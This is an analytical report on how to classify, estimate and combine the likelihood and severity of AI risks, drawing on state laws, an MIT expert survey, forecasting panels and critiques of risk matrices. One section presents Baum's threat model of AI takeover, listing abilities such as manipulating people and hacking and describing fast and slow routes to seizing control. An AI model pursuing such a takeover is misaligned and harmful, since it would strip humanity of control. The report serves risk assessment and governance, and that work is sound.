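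Under the state laws, whether a risk is catastrophic depends on its cause as well as its size. Suppose 300 patients die over a year because a model gives many hospitals the wrong doses. California would not count this risk as catastrophic, because the deaths don't come from a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the list of three. Saeri and colleagues' levels don't depend on cause, so 300 deaths would still be severe. A general list of AI risks that uses California's figures should leave out its conditions about cause, because they would exclude ordinary accidents.

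### Choosing cut-offs for three classes

A government or funder looking at society as a whole could reasonably merge the experts' bottom three levels and keep the other two:

| Class | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Fewer than 100 | Under $100 million |
| Medium | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $100 billion |
| Large | More than 1 million | Over $100 billion |

The main advantage is that anyone using these classes can also use the existing expert ratings. The table also closes a gap in the original scale, where severe losses stop at 10 billion dollars and catastrophic ones start at 100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had planned to start the catastrophic level at 10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year.

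The hospital attack would be medium on this scale. Mass unemployment, which Grey and Segerie place in their middle level, would be large if it cost more than 100 billion dollars. The large class would also include everything from a million deaths to extinction, so anyone who agrees with Bostrom that extinction is in a category of its own should mark existential risks separately within it.

Smaller organisations need lower cut-offs. A bank whose AI risks all come to less than 100 million dollars would otherwise give them all the same label. It might start its large class at a loss that would threaten its solvency, and divide the range below that by powers of ten. Its large risks would then be small ones for a national government, so an organisation should state its cut-offs whenever it shares its labels with others.

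### Tiers that measure something other than harm

The European Union's AI Act sets its risk tiers mostly by how AI is used. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated parts of life. It places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone qualifies for a loan. It generally requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and places few or no duties on most other uses. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

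A company can often work out its tier from what a system is for, without estimating how likely harm is or how many people it would affect, which makes the tiers practical as law. But a hiring tool that screens 50 applicants is in the same tier as one that screens 5 million, so the tier can't show which deserves more attention. Vei and colleagues complain that frameworks built around such rules leave practitioners to decide what "high" and "low" risk mean.

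OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical" to classify AI capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human intervention. Testing whether a model has reached a level is easier than forecasting deaths. But these capabilities are an early step towards harm, and the death toll also depends on who has access to the model and how well defences work.

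Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) prefer tiers based on expected harm where possible. Their memo, *Risk Tiers*, came out of an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and suggests four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. Each tier would have a response set in advance, such as extra safeguards or a halt to deployment. As an illustration, they say a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. The number of tiers and the cut-offs should depend on how much risk society will tolerate.

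Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks suit this approach because organisations already record many incidents and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. Loss of control is harder because its possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may never fit a numerical scale. For these risks, they propose using a full scenario to define the top tier and partial versions of it to define the lower ones. For election manipulation, the top tier might be an AI-run campaign that overturns a national result, and a lower tier might be a campaign that reaches millions of voters without changing the result. Agreeing on the scenarios beforehand at least prevents people from redefining "serious" after an incident.

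Other researchers focus on a single threshold, above which a risk is intolerable. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define such thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, advises them to leave a margin of safety. For example, if a society refused to tolerate a risk of 1,000 deaths and its estimates could be ten times too low, it could set the threshold at 100 estimated deaths. The paper argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for precise ones could mean acting only after the harm has occurred.

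An early draft of the Berkeley guidance covered only the misuse of dangerous capabilities. After consulting outside experts, Raman and colleagues extended it to broader harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Their definition of intolerable risk now includes severe harm to human rights and an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". This covers more of what people fear from AI, but it makes the boundary harder to set, because groups may disagree about which changes in norms are unwelcome. The researchers don't recommend a standard severity scale or draw explicit red lines.

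### Comparing deaths with money

When a risk can qualify for a class by either the number of deaths or the amount of money lost, the cut-offs imply how much money ranks equally with one death. That amount is the money cut-off divided by the death cut-off. The figures below take "thousands" of people to mean 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" to mean 200 billion.

| Cut-off | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
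|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, catastrophic | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Nobody involved claims that these are the values of a life, and the first two rows also count injuries. The people who set the cut-offs may simply have chosen round numbers, but the ratios still affect rankings. On the experts' scale, a fraud that costs 100 billion dollars and kills nobody is catastrophic, while an attack that kills 900,000 people and does 5 billion dollars of damage is only severe. Most people would surely reverse that order. Anyone setting cut-offs should do the same division and check whether they can defend the result.

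### Placing rights, privacy and democracy on the scale

Harms to rights, privacy and democracy have no natural unit. Saeri and colleagues handled them by describing what each level looks like for ten kinds of harm. They adapted the descriptions from existing frameworks and tested them on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they used the scale. The full version, published by MIT FutureTech, also covers infrastructure, property, the environment, harmful content and unequal treatment. Shortened, five of its columns are:

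| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Rights | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands | Election interference | Up to 1,000 people's identifiable data |
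| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people's identifiable data |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Authoritarian takeover | Over 1 million people's data |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state |

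Placing different kinds of harm in the same row is a value judgement. Election interference ranks with injuries that kill nobody, systematic voter suppression with 1 to 99 casualties, and an authoritarian takeover with mass casualties. A breach of 1.1 million people's data is rated severe, as is the attack that killed 300. That last comparison is hard to accept if the data are email addresses, but easier if they are medical records that an oppressive government could use.

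Saeri and colleagues themselves doubt that the descriptions within a level are equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Correcting this would not change the label, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit. It would matter to anyone who converted the labels into numbers, because the harm would be a hundred times the minimum for that level.

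The researchers also point out that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and may have found the levels easier to imagine for attacks than for slow social changes. No column covers harm to animals or to AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the column on rights when rating the welfare of AI systems, which many found difficult. The researchers caution that the resulting low ratings do not necessarily mean experts consider the issue unimportant.

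Most events cause several kinds of harm at once, and the experts were told to rate each event by the highest level that any one harm reached. This rule is simple and avoids having to add together unlike harms, such as voter suppression and financial loss, but it ignores how harms accumulate. An event that kills 90 people, costs 90 million dollars and suppresses votes across a country is rated "substantial", the same as one that kills a single person. A description placed at the wrong level can also determine the rating by itself. If the privacy column is too strict, every large data leak will be rated "severe" whatever else happens.

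Another approach is to rank harms without giving them numbers. Vei and colleagues argue that precise severity scores are often arbitrary, and cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different ratings. They therefore rely on people's judgements of which harms are worse. A ranking can show that losing the right to vote is worse than losing 1,000 dollars without saying how much worse. But multiplying a rank by a probability does not give expected harm, because the gap between first and second place might be 10 per cent or a thousandfold.

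The most informative approach is to label each kind of harm separately and publish those labels beside the overall one. A surveillance system might be rated small for deaths, medium for financial losses and large for violations of rights. Readers who disagree with the overall label could then see which comparison between harms produced it and substitute their own.

### Who should make the comparison

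Experts can estimate better than the public how many people a cyberattack would kill or how long a surveillance system would last, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of free elections. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of risk levels an important political question, which governments have so far largely left to AI companies. They suggest surveying affected populations, and Raman and colleagues recommend that governments, companies, researchers and civil society deliberate together.

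The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an "Alignment Assembly" that tried to involve the public. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region, completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. They chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. The organisers scored each of the 136 statements by how often it won. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond.

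The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The top five statements all came from participants, not the organisers. When the Collective Intelligence Project grouped the statements, oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific risk, the highest of which was misuse. By contrast, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey ranked overreliance and unsafe use 20th of 24 by severity.

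The contrast does not prove that the public and experts weigh harms differently. Participants in the assembly were choosing what they wanted to ensure, not rating how bad each outcome would be, and the winning statement combined two concerns. A person could think overreliance is less harmful than a biological attack but still want action on it first. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the results may leave out some of the strongest fears.

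Choosing between pairs is still a promising method, because people can compare two outcomes without inventing a score for either. Setting cut-offs this way would require pairs that describe harms and their amounts. Experts could write realistic descriptions, a representative panel could compare them after hearing arguments on each side, and an elected body could adopt or reject the result. The panel might consider, for example, whether it would be worse for 100 people to die or for criminals to obtain the medical records of 100 million. If most members thought the deaths worse, the experts' cut-off for severe privacy harm, at 1 million people, would be at least a hundred times too low for medical records.

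## Estimating how likely and how severe each risk is

Once the cut-offs are in place, analysts estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. They can draw on years of loss figures for fraud, but they have no such data for an AI takeover and must rely on expert surveys, forecasts and models. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01 per cent to above 20 per cent, partly because researchers define "catastrophe" differently.

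### Incident records

Records are most useful for harms that happen often. In 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Reported losses grew by about 27 per cent a year, and at that rate they would reach roughly $87 billion in 2031. The institute's panel of AI experts gave lower median forecasts for that year, of $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Both medians imply that growth will slow, even if AI advances quickly. It might, since three years is a short trend and reported losses can rise simply because more victims come forward.

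The FBI's total also includes crimes in which AI played no part. To estimate the size of an AI risk, an analyst needs to know how much AI adds to the losses that would have happened anyway. In the two forecasts, losses in 2031 are $24 billion higher with fast AI progress than with slow progress. This difference gives a rough idea of what AI adds, but neither forecast assumes a world without AI.

One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues raised the same difficulty with a medical example. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The expert suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But the size of the harm depends on what would replace the formula. If the alternative is an expensive blood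 test that these patients' insurance might not cover, dropping the formula would not save all of them.

Several years without a rare disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a type of catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year, there would still be about a two in three chance of four years passing without one. Even at 50 per cent a year, that chance would be one in 16. AI systems also change so quickly that the last four years may be a poor guide to the next four.

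### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues' survey, the source of the five-level severity scale, also provides the most detailed expert estimates across many AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds.

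Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels to show how likely each level of harm was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe here is harm at the top severity level, which starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

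These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

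The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 per cent, while power centralisation was at 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

Mitigations also changed the ranking of risks. Competitive dynamics dropped to 7 per cent, well below environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think the most likely catastrophes are easier to prevent, or may expect work already under way to succeed. Higher estimates can also fall further because they start higher. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't cover which mitigations would work.

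The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the public's responsibility scores were mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

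Saeri and colleagues argue that this gap weakens the incentive to act. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the cost, but everyone benefits. Air passengers are also more exposed to crashes than the engineers who design planes, but aviation makes up for this with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. In AI, these are new or missing. Developers know the most about their systems but bear only part of the harm if they underestimate a risk, which is a reason not to rely on their estimates alone.

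Some of the experts disagreed about who is responsible. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that blaming manufacturers for stabbings would only lead them to make blunt knives. This dispute is largely about values, so better data would not settle it.

### How far to trust the panel's figures

The percentages are averages of experts' estimates, which can hide sharp disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and one puts it at 90 per cent, the mean is 9.9 per cent, a figure none of them would accept. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The intervals in the table estimate how much each average might change with a different set of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. All five intervals overlap, so the order within the top five means little.

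The panel was also not a random sample. The researchers could track invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 took part. Others came through targeted outreach or volunteered through a public form, and people worried about AI may be more willing to volunteer. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America.

Experts rated only their own subjects, so each risk in effect had a different panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People may choose to study a risk because they think it is serious, which would raise the scores for every subject, but not necessarily by the same amount. A separate question, which let all the experts choose three top concerns from the full list, gives a partial check. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 24 per cent. Specialists' tendency to rate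 their own subjects highly therefore can't fully explain why those two risks rank so high. Competitive dynamics, though, was not among the top five concerns.

Respondents may also have imagined different mitigations. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in only one sentence because they feared that details, such as a share of GDP to spend, would influence the answers. One expert might have pictured voluntary audits and another binding limits on what companies can release. The fall from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

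The main problem with sorting the risks by size is that their scores are so close together. With mitigations, the panel on average gave each of the 24 risks between a 5 and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the most likely is rated less than two and a half times as likely as the least likely. The true probabilities could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The format may be one cause, because someone dividing 100 points among five boxes can easily leave 5 in the last one and is unlikely to enter 0.01. One expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years and gave it only a small chance, yet the panel's average for toxic content was at least 5 per cent.

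The financial threshold may be another cause. Losses of $20 billion a year add up to $100 billion over five years, and one expert thought it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. If experts added up losses this way, some of the probability they assigned to catastrophe was for large, spread-out costs rather than a million deaths. The published averages do not separate the two.

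It would also be a mistake to combine the 24 figures into one, because the risks overlap and one catastrophe could cause another. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89 per cent. If they all tended to happen together, that chance could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

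*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's online summary, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is true when the estimate is reliable, as when an engineer calculates that a dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but the researchers describe their own figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, is more cautious in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an interview with Burnham, where he presents the results as what experts think deserves attention now. Read that way, the survey is good evidence that weapons and cyberattacks belong near the top of a list, but weak evidence that any risk on the list is too unlikely to worry about.

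### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasting projects try to improve on expert opinion by including superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3 per cent for human extinction caused by AI this century, and estimates from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030 that kills about 800 million people. They note that experts in a subject often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

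The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

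| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030, the slow-progress figure is within the range from the earlier tournaments, and the rapid-progress figure is about three times the top of that range.

To use the table, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 30 per cent chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4 per cent. At 70 per cent, it would be 7.6 per cent. Two people who agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be can still disagree about the total if they expect AI to advance at different speeds. The panellists also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

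LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If one does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031.

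That figure is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. The chance of a disaster should fall as the size of the disaster rises, because every event that kills a million people also kills 50. The estimates don't follow that pattern:

| Smallest event that counts | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | About 16% by 2031 | LEAP experts |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21.5% by 2030, from dangerous capabilities alone | Saeri and colleagues |
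| Deaths of more than 10% of people | 0.08 to 1% by 2030 | LEAP experts |

Differences in method could account for some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues counted harms to rights and democracy, and their experts may have added up losses over five years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. But the Delphi experts may also have been more worried. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but that is still a large difference, equivalent to the difference between a 20 per cent risk and a 2 per cent one.

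For harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, forecasters can sometimes use an index. LEAP used the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings of democracy to ask how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already are. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them. An analyst could place that outcome on a severity scale, which is harder to do with a general fear that AI will weaken democracy.

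Precise questions can exclude important events that don't meet their definitions. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this restriction because the models were already public.

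Careless reporting of a question can also mislead readers. In an early LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented some answers as the probabilities of different AI futures, but the question had asked people to predict what share of the panel would later choose each future. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions whose answers became known within a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting global catastrophes, so accurate forecasts of elections or oil prices are only indirect evidence of skill at predicting them. The forecasts for 2030 can be checked soon, but if no catastrophe happens by then, that outcome will be almost equally consistent with a forecast of 0.08 per cent and one of 1 per cent.

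### Polls of researchers and economists

Surveys of AI researchers can seem to contradict one another when they ask different questions. In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, based on a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* countered that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. Misuse came up in 9.9 per cent of answers, misinformation in 8.8 per cent and the effect on jobs in 7.1 per cent, while only 3 per cent named existential risk.

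The two results are compatible. A researcher could believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misuse, which is already happening. People weigh likelihood, severity and how soon the harm might come when they name their greatest worry, so nobody can work out a probability from their answers.

A September 2026 poll of finance experts has a similar limitation, since it did not ask about extinction. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a University of Chicago column, mentions the recent public debate about extinction but then turns to the risk that investors have put too much money into AI. The center asked its panel whether that investment endangers the wider economy and whether the way AI companies finance one another adds to the danger.

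The answers in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* show that a simple "agree" reveals little about the size of a risk. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed that there was a risk to the economy, but thought the expected benefits easily justified it. John Cochrane of Stanford accepted that investors were making a big bet, but disagreed because he thought wars and financial crises were more dangerous. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought that money circulating among AI companies makes the system more fragile, while Jonathan Parker of MIT thought that lending by chip suppliers to their customers keeps more of the risk out of banks and pension funds. Estimating the size of a crash would require working out who holds the debt.

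An investment crash could easily be a large risk by the $100 billion cut-off. Goldman Sachs expects global capital spending on AI to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, so losing a tenth of one year's spending would be enough. But the harm would come from investors' decisions rather than anything AI systems do, and none of the 24 MIT subdomains clearly covers it, so anyone who wants to rank it has to add an entry.

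### Modelling the path to a harm

Instead of asking for one overall probability, an analyst can estimate each step on the way to a harm. This works well when someone can measure the steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10 million calls a year with cloned voices, 2 per cent of people stay on the line, 5 per cent of those pay, and each loses $2,000. The total loss is:

10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $20 million

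A bank could check each figure against its own records. It could also see that a warning would save $10 million if it halved the share of people who pay.

For an AI takeover, most of the steps are guesswork. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier theories and identified six abilities that might let AI systems take control of the world: improving their own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and producing economic value. A seventh characteristic is having goals that would lead the systems to take over and cause a catastrophe. Baum's simplified model is:

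R = P₁(C1, …, C6) × P₂(C7)

The risk of a takeover catastrophe is the chance that AI systems could take over, which depends on the six abilities, multiplied by the chance that they have dangerous goals. If the first chance were 10 per cent and the second 20 per cent, the risk would be 2 per cent.

Baum does not fill in the numbers, because the theory is too uncertain. The seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient, and their importance may vary by scenario. A single system that seized power quickly might rely on hacking. In a slower takeover, people might hand over the economy voluntarily until they could no longer take it back, so hacking might hardly matter.

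The abilities may also develop together, in which case multiplying their probabilities can understate the risk. Suppose a takeover needed all six abilities and each had a 50 per cent chance of emerging. If they were independent, the chance of all six emerging would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. If the same advances in AI produced all of them at once, it would be 50 per cent. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate that part of the risk 32-fold, even if the estimate for each ability were correct.

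Even without numbers, the model helps an analyst decide what to watch. In 2024, Baum judged that language models fell well short of the abilities a takeover might need, but that judgment is now too old to rely on. Slattery sees hacking, for instance, as one of the areas where AI is improving fastest. An analyst can reassess each ability on the same list in newer language models, which is more informative than asking whether takeover "feels" more likely.

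### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A model may produce a tiny probability because the danger really is tiny, or because someone has made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that, for very unlikely catastrophes, the second possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

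A risk analysis is flawed if it contains a serious error in its theory, assumptions or arithmetic. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the real risk if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk, which is 1,000 times the published estimate. More detailed calculations would barely change the total, so checking the theory and assumptions for errors would be a much better use of the analyst's time.

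Baum cites this argument as a reason to study extreme risks even when experts agree that they are minimal. The argument matters much less for larger probabilities. If an estimate of 20 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the true figure in that case is 5 per cent, the combined estimate falls only to 18.5 per cent. A 20 per cent estimate can be far too high or far too low, while an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

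The chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed is hard to estimate, because there is then no analysis to rely on. A determined pessimist could pick a number high enough to make any risk alarming. One safeguard is to ask what someone would have estimated before seeing the analysis, and another is to commission a second analysis. If two analyses each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If both rely on the same mistaken theory, the second adds almost no protection.

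An analyst should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. A forecaster who gives a 0.08 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe may already have allowed for being wrong about how AI works, whereas a figure from a formula like Baum's reflects only the uncertainties someone has put into it. The analyst should therefore apply the correction mainly to model results, especially those that would move a potentially catastrophic risk to the bottom of the list.

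## Combining likelihood and severity into one size

Once each risk has a likelihood and a severity, an analyst has to combine them into one label. The simplest method is to class a risk by severity alone. Another is to multiply likelihood by severity and class the risk by the result, its expected harm. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a rating to each pairing of a likelihood band and a severity band. The choice of method matters because the same risk can be large by severity, medium by expected harm and small on a matrix.

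### Two risks under three rules

Imagine that a medical AI system has a 50 per cent chance each year of a failure that kills 200 people. A virus designed with AI has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of escaping from a laboratory and killing 10 million. Each risk has only one harmful outcome, so its expected harm is its likelihood multiplied by its severity:

medical failure: 0.5 × 200 = 100 deaths a year

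virus escape: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

The table sorts both risks using the cut-offs proposed earlier, 100 and 1 million deaths. On the matrix, a likelihood below 1 per cent a year is low and one above 10 per cent is high. A risk counts as small on the matrix if either its likelihood or its severity is low.

| Rule | Medical failure | Virus escape |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | Medium | Large |
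| Expected harm per year | Medium | Medium |
| Risk matrix | Medium | Small |

The matrix puts the virus below the medical failure, although its expected harm is ten times greater.

Sorting risks by severity alone avoids the need to estimate probabilities, which for an AI takeover are partly guesswork. It also keeps a catastrophe among the large risks even if an analyst wrongly thinks it improbable. But almost anything has a terrible worst case. A chatbot that gives bad advice to a head of state could, in principle, start a nuclear war. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), a public list of emergencies the country might face, deals with this by rating a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk, excluding highly unlikely ones. This is sensible, but it still depends on likelihood, because someone has to decide what is too unlikely to include.

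Expected harm makes full use of the estimates of both likelihood and severity. A funder who faces many independent risks and has good estimates for them should save the most lives in the long run by counting every expected death equally. This argument is weaker for a risk like extinction, which can happen only once and would leave no future in which gains and losses could average out.

Classing risks by expected harm also makes the label depend on disputed forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute gives forecasts for a catastrophe by 2030 that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Its 0.08 per cent forecast for slow AI progress implies at least 640,000 expected deaths (0.0008 × 800 million), which could be just short of the large class. Its 1 per cent forecast for rapid progress implies at least 8 million, which is well inside that class. The risk is large in both cases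 if it is classed by severity alone.

### What is wrong with risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), is the best-known criticism of matrices. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. It can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

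Wide bands cause range compression. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance to engineers, points out that if each likelihood band and each severity band covers a factor of ten, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The three classes for AI risks are far wider. A cell that covers likelihoods of 1 to 10 per cent and 100 to 1 million deaths includes risks with anywhere from 1 to 100,000 expected deaths.

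Reversals happen because the cells are rectangular. On a plot of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a less likely risk must be more severe to match. The cells' horizontal and vertical edges can't follow that curve, so some points in a higher-rated cell have less expected harm than some points in a lower-rated one.

Cox asked what a matrix would have to look like to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, lists three conditions:

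- Every risk in a top-rated cell is greater than every risk in a bottom-rated cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity can't move a risk from the bottom rating to the top without passing through a middle one.
- Risks of equal size get the same rating, as far as a grid allows, at the top and bottom of the scale.

Only one three-by-three grid with three ratings satisfies them, and it is the one used above for the virus:

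| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Small | Medium | Large |
| Medium likelihood | Small | Medium | Medium |
| Low likelihood | Small | Small | Small |

Even this grid can reverse the order of a small and a medium risk. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, a risk with a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 1 has an expected harm of 0.30 and counts as small. A risk that scores 0.35 on both has an expected harm of about 0.12 and counts as medium.

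The problem is worse for AI risks, because equal steps are useless when severity runs from one death to eight billion. With the wider bands this range needs, the grid violates even Cox's condition about top and bottom ratings. It would rate a 0.9 per cent chance of human extinction as small (72 million expected deaths) and an 11 per cent chance of just over a million deaths as large (about 110,000 expected deaths).

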